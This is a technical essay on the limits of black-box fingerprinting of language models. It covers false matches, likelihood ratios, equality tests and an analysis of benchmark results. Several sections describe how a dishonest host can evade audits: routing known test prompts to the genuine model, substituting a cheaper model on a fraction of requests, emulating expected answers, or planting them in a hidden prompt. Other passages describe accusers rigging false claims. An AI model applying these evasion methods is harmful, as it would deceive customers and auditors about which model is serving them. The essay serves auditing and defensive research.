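# The limits of black-box model fingerprinting: false matches, evasion and what similar outputs can prove

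## What black-box fingerprinting is and the errors it can make

Black-box fingerprinting is the practice of identifying an AI model from its answers alone. The person doing it has black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but can't see its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves. For example, suppose a customer pays a company for access to model A, a large language model (LLM), which is a program that generates text. The model runs on the company's machines, so if the company quietly ran a cheaper model B or a cut-down copy of A instead, the customer would have only the answers to judge by.

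*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that a provider can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. The provider may also fine-tune the model (train it further) or add hidden marks to its outputs, possibly without telling anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) deals with a cruder version of the problem in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known commercial models.

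Developers worry about the reverse case, in which somebody else's product secretly runs on their model. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, which companies with more than 700 million monthly users may use only if they request a licence. Meta can enforce that term only if it can tell where Llama 2 is running. Security testers also want to identify models, since many attacks work best against one particular version. This was the motivation for *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024).

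All these cases involve a known model, called the reference model, and a suspect model whose identity or origin is in question. The host is whoever runs the suspect model and controls what its interface returns. An endpoint is one address at which a provider serves a model. An accuser is anyone who claims the suspect model is theirs or a modified version of theirs.

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. When Gubri and colleagues tried this, Mixtral-8x7B identified itself as BlenderBot 3.0, a different developer's model. They think such mistakes probably arise when developers fine-tune one model on the outputs of another. A host can also dictate the reply through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. With a suitable system prompt, GPT-4 Turbo identified itself as Claude.

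### Four questions behind one match

When a fingerprint test comes back positive, it is tempting to conclude that the two models are "the same". That could mean at least four things:

- The suspect model runs on the same weights as the reference model.
- Somebody made the suspect model by modifying the reference model's weights. This is descent, or lineage.
- Somebody trained the suspect model on the reference model's outputs. This is distillation, and the two models need not have any weights in common.
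- The suspect model is the reference model in the same configuration, with the same numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings (the settings that control how much randomness goes into each answer).

Shared descent, identical weights and matching answers don't always occur together. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 descends from Llama 2 but has different weights. Two endpoints can run identical weights and give different answers if one host has added a long system prompt.

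A test that is sound for one of these questions can therefore be useless for another. Gao and colleagues test whether an endpoint's answers follow exactly the same probability distribution as the reference model's, so even a lightly fine-tuned copy counts as different. That suits the paying customer, but it would mislead an owner looking for fine-tuned copies, because the test is designed to report them as different. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) instead looks for behaviour typical of the reference model's family. Its stated goal is "not to prove byte-level equality", and a match doesn't show whether the weights have changed.

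Pasquini and colleagues try to identify the model version however the host has set it up, so they look for questions whose answers stay stable across system prompts and sampling settings. A security tester needs this, but a customer cannot use it to learn whether the host has altered those settings. Gubri and colleagues define their task as verifying an exact match between two models. But they report that their method still works after minor changes to the model, so a positive result cannot rule out a slightly altered copy.

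Distillation causes the most confusion, because authors disagree on whether it counts as copying. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fine-tuning someone's model from distilling it through its API, the interface through which software sends the model requests. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a model stolen in either case. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a derived model as one that inherits a substantial portion of the original's learned parameters. But its benchmark also counts distilled models as derived, and it describes distillation as training a smaller model to mimic a larger one. A smaller model trained from scratch on the larger one's answers would not meet the survey's definition. A published result about "derived" models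 may therefore include some that inherited no weights from the original.

### Extracting and verifying a fingerprint

Most methods have the same two steps, which Shao and colleagues write as two functions:

Extract(M_o) → F_o

Verify(M_s, F_o) → 1 or 0

Here M_o is the reference model and M_s the suspect. The first function turns the reference model into a fingerprint F_o, a compact record of something distinctive about it. The second checks whether the suspect shows a similar fingerprint and returns 1 for a match. With black-box access, the second function can only send queries to the suspect and examine the replies. A customer pays for each query, so the number of queries is usually small.

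In one family of methods, the fingerprint is a list of queries q_i, each with an expected response r_i that other models should be unlikely to give. The score is the share of queries on which the suspect comes close enough to the expected response:

V = (1/n) × (number of queries i for which Sim(M_s(q_i), r_i) ≥ μ)

Sim measures how alike two responses are, and μ is the similarity required for a single hit. The tester declares a match if V exceeds a second threshold, τ.

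TRAP belongs to this family. It adds a suffix of seemingly arbitrary characters to a request for a random number. The owner, who has access to the reference model's weights, adjusts the suffix until that model reliably answers with a chosen number, such as 314. Other models should answer with some arbitrary number, because the suffix wasn't tuned for them. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to common-sense questions. It searches for prefixes that make the reference model answer incorrectly, for example that the sun rises in the north, and then counts how many of these errors the suspect also makes. Jin and colleagues reason that the errors depend on quirks of the reference model that a fine-tuned copy tends to keep. A prefix must not itself suggest the wrong answer, because unrelated models might then repeat it and be falsely matched. *ProFLingo* therefore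 builds its prefixes from word fragments and excludes words linked to the target answer.

Some fingerprinting methods identify a model by the style of its answers, so they don't need it to give a prescribed answer. LLMmap sends the suspect model up to eight questions, some of them about the model itself, such as when its developer last updated it. The replies are often invented, but they are still useful if different models tend to invent different things. In LLMmap's closed-set form, a trained classifier then picks the most likely of 42 known versions, so its answer is wrong whenever the suspect is not among them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a serious practical limit, because new models keep appearing. LLMmap also has an open-set form, which turns the replies into a numerical signature and compares it with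 a database to which users can add new models.

Statistical comparison treats the problem as one of two samples. Let P be the reference model's distribution over answers and Q the endpoint's. Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts from both and test the hypothesis that P = Q. Their measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

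E is an average, p and p′ are two answers drawn from P, q and q′ are two drawn from Q, and k is a score for how alike two answers to the same prompt are. In the preferred version, k counts the positions at which the two texts agree. If the endpoint serves the reference model, answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from a single source do, and the terms cancel. A large value is evidence that the sources differ, while a small one is weaker evidence that they are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a passed test as proof that the endpoint serves the model faithfully, since the test covers only the samples collected.

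Some newer methods compare how answers change. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that independently developed models can give similar answers, so similarity alone is poor evidence. The method sends both models the same queries with a few adjacent letters swapped, converts the answers into numerical vectors, and compares how each misspelling shifts the two models' vectors. A score like this is the same whichever model the tester puts first, so even if it correctly detects a family relationship, it cannot show which model is the parent.

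All of these are intrinsic fingerprints, which rely on the model as it already is. A developer can instead train a planted fingerprint into the model before release. Xu and colleagues train a model to give the same reply, ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog"), to ten secret keys, which are strings of odd characters that no ordinary user would type. If a suspect model gives that reply to the keys, the developer has reason to think that it descends from the released model. Later designs are meant to be less conspicuous. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use natural-looking questions paired with sensible but uncommon replies. Jin and colleagues stress the drawback that nobody can plant a fingerprint in a model that has already leaked.

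Researchers disagree about whether a planted mark is a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues insist that it is, and reserve "watermark" for methods that mark a model's output. Jin and colleagues reply that their scheme is a watermark because it alters the model, and Shao and colleagues agree. Among later papers, *Stemma* (2026) defines fingerprinting as non-invasive, which excludes planted marks, while Han and colleagues count embedded patterns as one family of fingerprinting. The label doesn't change what a test can detect, but it does affect any general claim that "fingerprinting" is or is not reliable.

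### False matches and missed matches

A false match is a test result that identifies the suspect model as the reference model, or as derived from it, when it is neither. A missed match is a negative result for a suspect that is the reference model or derived from it. Either error can be accidental or caused by a dishonest host or accuser.

Gubri and colleagues found accidental errors of both kinds when they tested a simple fingerprint. They asked several models for a random string of four digits. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B all gave 1234 every time, so a tester who used that answer as the fingerprint of one would also match the other two. Llama-2-13B-chat always gave a more distinctive answer, 4529, under its default system prompt. Under other ordinary system prompts it settled on different numbers, so a tester expecting 4529 would have missed it. Fine-tuning and quantization can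 also disturb a fingerprint, as can retrieval-augmented generation, in which the host adds outside documents to the user's question.

A dishonest host can cause either error on purpose. In Nasery, Contente and colleagues' threat model, the host has a copy of someone else's model and wants to keep giving customers useful answers while preventing the owner's test from identifying the model. The host has an advantage because it handles every query and reply. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) consider a host with the opposite aim, who charges for a strong model and makes a weaker one pass for it.

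Researchers turned their attention to dishonest accusers later than to model thieves. Liu and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, describe a dispute between an accuser and a suspect, with a judge who checks the evidence. The accuser supplies the test inputs and may have picked ones on which independently trained models also give the "identifying" response. *FIT-Print* (2025) calls this a false claim attack. Requiring the accuser to register the evidence in advance, with a secure timestamp, proves when it existed but not that it is unique to the accuser's model. An accuser has nothing to gain from a missed match, but precautions against false claims can cause one, because a judge who demands closer agreement before accepting a claim will miss more real copies.

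Who is harmed by an error depends on the purpose of the test. When an owner searches for copies of a model, a false match can lead to an accusation against a developer who built a model independently, and a missed match leaves the owner unable to enforce the licence. In a customer's audit, a match clears the provider, so a false match leaves the customer paying the premium price for a weaker model, and a missed match makes an honest provider look as if it swapped the model. Errors can also harm people who never ran a test. Gao and colleagues note that public benchmarks such as HELM evaluate models through third-party endpoints, so if a provider serves a degraded copy and nobody notices, the published scores will understate what the original model can do.

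## How strongly a match supports a claim of identity

A match is evidence of a relationship only if unrelated models rarely produce one. If two models both name Paris as the capital of France, that is no evidence of a shared origin, because nearly every model gives that answer. The answer 314, which Gubri and colleagues tune their prompt to produce, is much rarer. If unrelated models gave every whole number from 0 to 1,000 equally often, about 0.1% of their answers would be 314 by chance. But models give some numbers more often than others, so a tester has to measure how often unrelated models actually answer 314.

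### Likelihood ratios and base rates

The usual measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(match | derived) / P(match | unrelated)

The ratio is the true positive rate (the share of derived models that the test matches) divided by the false positive rate (the share of unrelated models that it matches). If the ratio is 1, the test matches derived and unrelated models equally often, so a match is no evidence that a model is derived.

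To turn the ratio into a probability, the tester also needs the base rate, the share of suspects that really are derived. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds after the match = odds before the match × LR

The best black-box test in the benchmark of Shao and colleagues matches 35.6% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 35.6. If an owner runs it on 5,000 suspects, of which 1 in 50 is derived, it would match about 36 of the 100 derived models and 49 of the 4,900 unrelated ones, so only about 42% of the matches would be correct. If half of the suspects are derived, about 97% of the matches would be correct.

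| Share of suspects that are derived | Probability of derivation after a match | Probability after no match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4% | 0.07% |

The last column shows that a negative result is only weak evidence against derivation. The test misses 64.4% of derived models, so an owner who started with a 50% estimate that the model was derived should still put the chance at 39% after a negative result.

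The base rate has to come from evidence other than the match, such as a leak or a former employee's account. An owner who suspects a model because its answers resemble those of the owner's model, and then tests for that similarity, is partly counting the same evidence twice.

The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation. Suppose models distilled from the reference model match 30% of the time. A match then favours descent over no relationship by a factor of 35.6, but it favours descent over distillation by a factor of only about 1.2 (35.6% to 30%).

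### AUC, fixed error rates and accuracy

Lowering the threshold for a match catches more derived models but also flags more unrelated ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate shows this trade-off at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

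AUC averages over thresholds that include ones nobody would use. An accuser cannot act on a test that wrongly matches 30% of unrelated models, yet AUC gives that part of the curve as much weight as any other. Partial AUC covers only low false positive rates, from 0 to 5% in Shao and colleagues' work. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, is a single point on the curve.

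The choice of measure can change which method looks better. In Shao and colleagues' results, TRAP has a higher AUC than Gao and colleagues' equality test (0.712 against 0.654). But at a 1% false positive rate, the equality test matches 35.6% of derived models and TRAP matches 22.7%. An owner who needs to avoid false accusations should therefore prefer the equality test, despite its lower AUC.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure when most pairs are unrelated. Shao and colleagues compare 13 reference models with 149 suspects, or 1,937 pairs. Based on their list of models, at most 279 of these pairs can be related, so labelling every pair "unrelated" would be correct at least 85.6% of the time. The four black-box methods have accuracies between 82.0% and 89.2%, and two of them, LLMmap and TRAP, are less accurate than that.

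### Combining several queries

Many planted fingerprints rely on a handful of fixed queries. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) used eight to test Xu and colleagues' "hedgehog" scheme. With so few queries, the result depends heavily on how many expected answers the tester requires to declare a match.

Suppose an unrelated model gives each expected answer 1% of the time and the queries are independent. If one expected answer out of eight is enough for a match, the false positive rate is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. If the tester requires two, it falls to about 0.27%. Now suppose a derived model gives each expected answer half of the time. It passes the one-answer rule 99.6% of the time and the two-answer rule 96.5% of the time. Requiring two answers instead of one therefore raises the likelihood ratio from about 13 to about 360, but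 misses a few more derived models. Requiring all eight would make false matches almost impossible but would miss more than 99% of derived models.

These figures no longer hold if the queries are correlated. In the extreme case, all eight queries detect the same habit, which 1% of unrelated models share. An unrelated model then gives either all eight expected answers or none, so the false positive rate is 1% under every rule. A tester who assumed independence would put the chance of eight accidental matches at 1 in 10¹⁶. Even if the pairwise correlation between results is only 0.1, forty queries estimate an average match rate only about as precisely as eight independent queries.

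A recent method shows how this affects real scores. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". Each candidate model m gets the score

Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

where the sum runs over the suspect's answers. For each one, n is the number of times m gave that answer when Parikh sampled it earlier, N is the number of times Parikh asked m the question, and V is the number of different answers across all models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, which treats the answers as independent.

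The questions are not fully independent. Parikh chose the ten most informative questions twice, using a different half of the samples each time, and only four questions appeared on both lists. Parikh's explanation is that many questions carry similar information, so chance decides which ones rank highest.

The scores are still good for ranking candidates, but they shouldn't be read as literal odds. Palmyra X5, a model sold by the company Writer, matches Alibaba's Qwen3 235B most closely, with a lead of 2.3 nats per question over the next candidate. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, and a difference of 2.3 nats is a factor of ten. Over 96 independent questions, that would come to odds of about 10⁹⁶ to 1. Even if those odds were real, they would only be odds that the match is Qwen3 rather than the runner-up, not evidence of whether Palmyra descends from Qwen3. Each model is the other's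 nearest neighbour, and Parikh concludes from this that they answer alike, not that one derives from the other.

### Many suspects and the rule of three

An owner who screens 149 unrelated models at a 1% false positive rate should expect about 1.5 false matches. If the errors are independent, there is a 78% chance of at least one. The same problem arises when somebody tries several tests on one suspect and reports the one that matched. Ten independent tests at 1% each give an unrelated model a 9.6% chance of matching at least once.

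The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match among 149 suspects at 1%, the owner would need a false positive rate of about 0.0067% per suspect. Parikh compared 96 endpoints with other endpoints for the same model and used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged endpoints.

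But it is hard to show that a test's error rate is that low. Suppose a tester tries n independent unrelated models and finds no false matches. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So finding no false matches among 300 independent models still allows a false positive rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 0.0067% would take about 45,000 such models without a false match.

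A record of no false matches never justifies an infinite likelihood ratio. If a test matched every derived model and none of 300 unrelated ones, its false-match rate could still be as high as 1%, and its ratio as low as 100. At that ratio, if 1 in 50 of the models tested were derived, a match would be correct about two times in three.

Independence matters here too, because Shao and colleagues' 149 suspects all come from seven original models. If the members of a family always matched or failed to match together, an error-free record would amount to only seven independent trials, and the true error rate could be as high as 35%. Small samples also limit claims of success. Parikh identified ten out of ten models on a second hosting service without knowing which was which, and gives a 95% interval of 69% to 100%.

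### When the true model is not on the list

A closed-set test, such as LLMmap's classifier, always misidentifies a model that is not on its list. When a model is one of the 94 on Parikh's list, his method identifies it correctly about 92.5% of the time from forty answers. According to Parikh, the method identifies a model from outside the list as its nearest relative on the list. If a tenth of the tested models came from outside, the overall success rate would be at most about 83%, and the output would not show which identifications to distrust.

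An open-set test can return "none of these", but learning when it should is difficult. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by asking them for random sequences of two symbols and measuring how the sequences depart from randomness. It tries to recognise the configuration as well as the model, so its list holds 237 combinations of 25 models with various temperatures, system prompts and precisions. When every combination tested was on the list, it identified the right one 77% of the time using 32 queries.

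They then left 10% of the combinations off the list. The test flagged only 41% of the samples from missing combinations as unseen, and only 23% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 15% of the samples from listed combinations, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. The test struggled largely because the missing combinations were so similar to listed ones. For 91% of the unseen samples, the closest listed combination differed in a single attribute, such as the system prompt. When the researchers made every missing combination differ from all listed ones in at least two attributes, the AUC for detecting them rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

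### What an equality test can conclude

Equality tests do not need the list because they compare an endpoint with one reference model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the null hypothesis, H₀, as both having the same distribution of answers on every prompt, so a difference in distribution on some prompts makes it false. The test rejects H₀ when the observed difference would be improbable if H₀ were true.

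A rejection shows that the outputs differ, but the weights may still be the same. *KBF* (2026), which audits resellers of model access with factual questions, interprets a rejection as inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the conditions tested. In Parikh's audit, an equality test flagged 22 of 96 endpoints as different from other endpoints for the same model, yet 18 of the 22 were still identified as the advertised model when Parikh compared them with the whole list. One ordinary cause of the differences was the reasoning setting, which determines whether a model works through a problem before it answers. Parikh also cites an earlier audit, AgentProv, in which a hidden system prompt led two equality tests to reject genuine models 67% and 53% of the time.

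A test that finds no difference between two sets of outputs is weak evidence that they came from the same model, unless the test has high power, meaning a high probability of detecting a difference when there is one. When Cai and colleagues tested for quantized copies, the power for smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. Their false alarm rate was 5%, so an endpoint serving the original model would pass 95% of the time. With power below 0.2, an endpoint serving a quantized copy would still pass at least 80% of the time. A pass is therefore at most about 1.2 times as likely with the original model as with the quantized copy.

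A difference can remain ambiguous even after a follow-up test, as one of Parikh's cases shows. An endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 gave answers that matched an older model, Kimi K2. Parikh then switched off reasoning at other K2.5 endpoints, and the three that gave usable answers also matched K2. The answers therefore don't show whether the first host was running K2 or K2.5 with reasoning off.

A test can also check whether two distributions are close rather than equal. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) defines a test that, with probability at least 1 − δ, accepts when the distance between the distributions is below a chosen ε and rejects when it is above. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible texts. A pass therefore has an explicit meaning, but the tester has to justify the choice of ε. The method also needs independent samples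 from the suspect model. The reference distribution must be simple enough for a weighted automaton, a type of finite-state machine, to describe, and a full LLM doesn't come in that form.

### Agreement on a finite number of queries

A tester can ask only finitely many questions. For any list of questions and any model A, a second system could send those questions to A and all others to a cheaper model B. No test confined to the list can tell this system from A, however many times the tester repeats each question. Cai and colleagues treat this as a practical threat, since a host may recognise published test prompts and serve the genuine model only for those.

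A host can also mix models at random. If it replaces the advertised model on 1% of requests, there is a 37% chance that 100 test queries all reach the genuine one, and then even a perfect method of comparing answers would not detect the substitution.

This argument is weaker if the host cannot tell test queries from ordinary traffic and the tester draws the queries at random from that traffic. The rule of three then applies again. If 300 queries all demonstrably reached the right model, the tester could put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of traffic sent to a substitute. In practice a single answer rarely proves which model wrote it, so the real limit is higher. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a test to use prompts that look like ordinary use and to keep its power when the host substitutes only some of the time. The tester must also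 assume that the host doesn't change the system between the test and later use.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) divides dishonest hosts into three tiers. An oblivious host swaps the model without inspecting traffic, a filtering host sends known test prompts to the genuine model, and an emulating host tries to reproduce the genuine model's distribution of short answers on arbitrary prompts. A match can be strong evidence of identity if the host is oblivious. It is weak evidence if the host filters and the test prompts are public, and no evidence if the host emulates the genuine model successfully.

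Even agreement on every possible query would not prove that two models have the same weights, because reordering a neural network's internal units rearranges its weights without changing its answers.

Formal impossibility results also exist, although some apply less directly than they may seem to. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) imagine an observer who sees an endless stream of a model's outputs and must eventually settle on the right model. They show that this can be impossible when there are infinitely many candidates. It is possible when the list is finite and each model is treated as a set of possible texts, because each model has some finite collection of outputs that rules out any candidate able to produce only some of its texts. But if the models differ only in how often they produce each text, two candidates are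 enough to make identification impossible.

That last result assumes that the observer learns only which texts occur, while an adversary controls their order and frequency. In the proof, both models can produce every string of the letter x, and the adversary presents the strings from shortest to longest. Yet one model produces the single letter x 37.5% of the time and the other 62.5%, so a tester who could draw 100 random answers would tell them apart more than 99% of the time. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the model's own distribution could reveal such differences. Their result therefore applies to an investigator holding texts that someone else selected, and much less to a tester who can query the model at will. Their point about infinite lists is harder to dismiss. They estimate that the number of fine-tuned variants people could make from open models and public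 datasets passed 30,000 by 2025 and was doubling about every six months. Most of these are only possible combinations, but because people could make any of them, no list of candidates can be complete.

*A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* (2014) proves a lower bound for a tester that can do more than sample from two unknown distributions over n outcomes. The tester can choose any subset of outcomes and receive a random draw from within it. Even so, it needs at least on the order of √(log log n) queries to reliably tell identical distributions from ones that differ by at least 1/4 in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. No fixed number of queries is therefore enough for every n. But the bound grows so slowly that it is only about three, up to a constant factor, when the outcomes are all possible 50-word texts, so it doesn't rule out a practical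 audit.

### What a report of error rates needs

A false positive rate measured only on models that are obviously different from the reference model will be low, but it won't hold in a real dispute. The comparison set should contain models that could plausibly be mistaken for the reference model, including independently trained models of similar size and date, other models from the same developer, and models distilled from the reference model. Distilled models need a separate error rate, because whether they count as false matches depends on the claim.

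The tester or judge who chooses the threshold should do so before seeing the test results. Richardeau and colleagues set theirs by hiding known combinations in turn and adjusting the test until it flagged half of them. It then flagged 41% of the combinations that were actually new. If they had chosen the threshold after seeing the results, they could have reported exactly 50% and hidden the shortfall.

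Gloaguen and colleagues fix the false positive rate by calculation. They train a model to favour a secret set of "green" words when it writes in French, and then measure

Z = (ĝ − g) / (β √(g(1 − g)/T))

where ĝ is the share of green words in the suspect's answers, g is the share expected from an unmarked model, T is the length of the text, and β corrects for extra variation. Suppose g is 50%, the suspect's share is 55% and β is 1. A text of 100 words gives Z = 1, which is unremarkable, while 1,000 words give Z ≈ 3.2, which an unmarked model would reach less than 0.1% of the time. (The method actually counts tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.) The evidence grows with the amount of text, which a scheme with a few fixed replies cannot offer. Still, the calculation covers only accidental matches by unmarked models. A model trained on the marked model's French answers might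 pick up the same preference without inheriting any weights.

Every rate also needs an interval that reflects the number of independent models. Shao and colleagues report a true positive rate of 35.6% with a spread of 0.7 percentage points, but this spread is the variation between repeated runs on the same models. With at most 279 related pairs, the sampling error alone is about 6 points either way, and more if related models behave alike. The 1% false positive rate corresponds to only about 17 pairs. The likelihood ratio of 35.6 is therefore much too uncertain to justify reporting it to one decimal place.

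Finally, the report should say what the host knew and include tests against a host who knows the method. Richardeau and colleagues assume an honest host, and compare their fingerprint to a licence plate, which is useful even though criminals can forge it. Assuming honesty is reasonable for a regulator keeping track of cooperative companies, but not for an owner pursuing a suspected thief. Parikh notes that a provider could send the method's public questions to the genuine model, supply the expected answers in a hidden prompt, or train a cheaper model to imitate those answers. Parikh has not tested the method against any of these.

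## Benchmark tests on openly published models

Openly published models are useful for checking fingerprint tests because developers who post a modified model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, normally say which model they started from. A researcher can then compare a test's result with the stated origin. Shao and colleagues used models of this kind to build LeaFBench, the benchmark in their survey, and the four black-box tests they ran on it did badly. Designers of newer methods report much better results, but the best of these come from collections of models they assembled themselves.

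### The models in LeaFBench

LeaFBench covers seven families of models. Each family descends from one base model, a model that has had only its initial training on large amounts of text. The base models are Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B, where "B" stands for billion parameters.

The families supply 149 suspects, but only 65 have distinct weights. These are six of the base models, one instruction-tuned model from each family (trained further to follow requests), and 52 models that people made by fine-tuning, quantization, distillation or merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. The other 84 suspects are the same seven instruction-tuned models, each run under 12 different settings, such as a role-playing system prompt or more random sampling.

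An owner may want to protect either a base model or its instruction-tuned version, so the six base models and seven instruction-tuned models all serve as reference models. Pairing each of these 13 with all 149 suspects gives 1,937 pairs, each labeled "derived" or "not derived".

### How the tests score a pair

Three of the four black-box tests come from earlier papers. LLMmap uses a neural network to convert each model's replies into a vector, then scores the pair by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Gao and colleagues' equality test computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of answers, and counts a smaller distance as a stronger match. TRAP counts how often the suspect model gives the number the owner chose in advance. It is the only one of the four tests that needs the reference model's weights.

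The fourth, Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting, is a simple baseline that Shao and colleagues designed themselves. Each tested model answers questions from four public datasets, which cover numerical reasoning about a text, moral judgement, biomedicine and programming. A separate model turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. The average of these vectors is the fingerprint, and the score is again a cosine similarity.

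For comparison, they also ran tests that use access to the suspect model's internals. The two best, HuRef and PDF, use its weights directly. HuRef compares combinations of weight matrices that stay the same if someone reorders the model's internal units, and PDF compares how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer.

| Test | What it sees of the suspect | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Accuracy |
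|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | Answers | 0.581 | 28.2% | 87.9% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| Equality test | Answers | 0.654 | 35.6% | 89.2% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The near-perfect results for HuRef and PDF show that the family relationships are real and still visible in the weights, but the black-box tests fail to recover them from the answers. In *SELF* (2025), which proposes a rival method for comparing weights, another team ran HuRef on the 65 suspects with their own weights and got similar results, with an AUC of 0.987 and a true positive rate of 88.8%. Every method in that comparison missed one merged model, which contains only a small contribution from TinyLlama.

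### What a test can score without recognising modified copies

Accuracies of 82% to 89% are weak evidence here, since labelling every pair "unrelated" would be at least 85.6% accurate. That minimum comes from the largest possible number of related pairs, which is 279. Each family has 19 to 25 suspects, including the different settings. Six families have two reference models, and TinyLlama's has one.

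LeaFBench seems to count whole families as related. HuRef gives a pair of models the same score in either order, and it has an AUC of 1.000 for 12 of the 13 reference models. It could hardly do so well unless the benchmark counted a base model as "derived" from its own instruction-tuned version. The benchmark therefore measures whether a test can recognise a family, not whether it can tell which member came first.

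A second imaginary test recognises identical weights perfectly but misses every modified copy. Each of the 7 instruction-tuned reference models has the same weights as 13 suspects (itself and its 12 settings), while each of the 6 base models matches only itself. The test would therefore match 7 × 13 + 6 = 97 of the 279 related pairs, or 34.8%, with no false matches. Its accuracy would be 90.6%, higher than that of any of the four real black-box tests. Only the equality test has a slightly higher true positive rate, and only at a 1% false positive rate. At the error rates an accuser could accept, these results give little reason to think that any of the four can recognise a modified copy.

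### The effect of each modification

Shao and colleagues list 13 types of suspect, one of which is the unmodified base model. The AUC for each type shows which changes do the most damage:

| Type of suspect | Number | Sentence embeddings | LLMmap | Equality test | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | 0.618 | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.586 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7 | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
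| Fine-tuned | 18 | 0.542 | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.619 |
| Fine-tuned through a few added or changed weights | 9 | 0.532 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.661 |
| Quantized | 9 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.743 |
| Merged | 9 | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.670 |
| Distilled | 7 | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.567 |
| General system prompt | 14 | 0.585 | 0.650 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Role-playing system prompt | 14 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.719 | 0.762 |
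| System prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 14 | 0.632 | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.750 |
| Changed sampling | 21 | 0.618 | 0.679 | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Retrieval of outside documents | 7 | 0.568 | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Reworded queries or added noise | 14 | 0.603 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.767 |

Changing a model's weights usually weakens these tests more than changing its settings. Fine-tuning lowers the equality test's score to 0.505, almost exactly chance. A system prompt that tells the model to answer as Elon Musk hardly affects any of the tests. Retrieval disrupts TRAP more than any other setting, lowering its AUC from 0.757 to 0.697. Averaged over all thresholds, TRAP performs unusually well on quantized models, but its partial AUC is 0.551 when only false positive rates up to 5% count, where 0.5 is about chance.

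The "distilled" row shows whether a test can still identify a model after it has been trained on another model's answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started with Qwen's weights and was then trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. LeaFBench lists it under Qwen. HuRef has an AUC of 1.000 on the distilled models, so they evidently do have inherited weights. LeaFBench doesn't test whether a model trained only on the reference model's answers would match the reference model.

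### Base models and instruction-tuned models

All four black-box tests do worse when the reference model is a base model than when it is instruction-tuned. TRAP's average AUC is 0.59 for base models and 0.84 for instruction-tuned ones. The averages are 0.54 and 0.78 for the equality test, 0.51 and 0.74 for LLMmap, and 0.49 and 0.67 for sentence embeddings. LLMmap's AUC for the Gemma base model is 0.257, which means unrelated suspects usually score higher than related ones.

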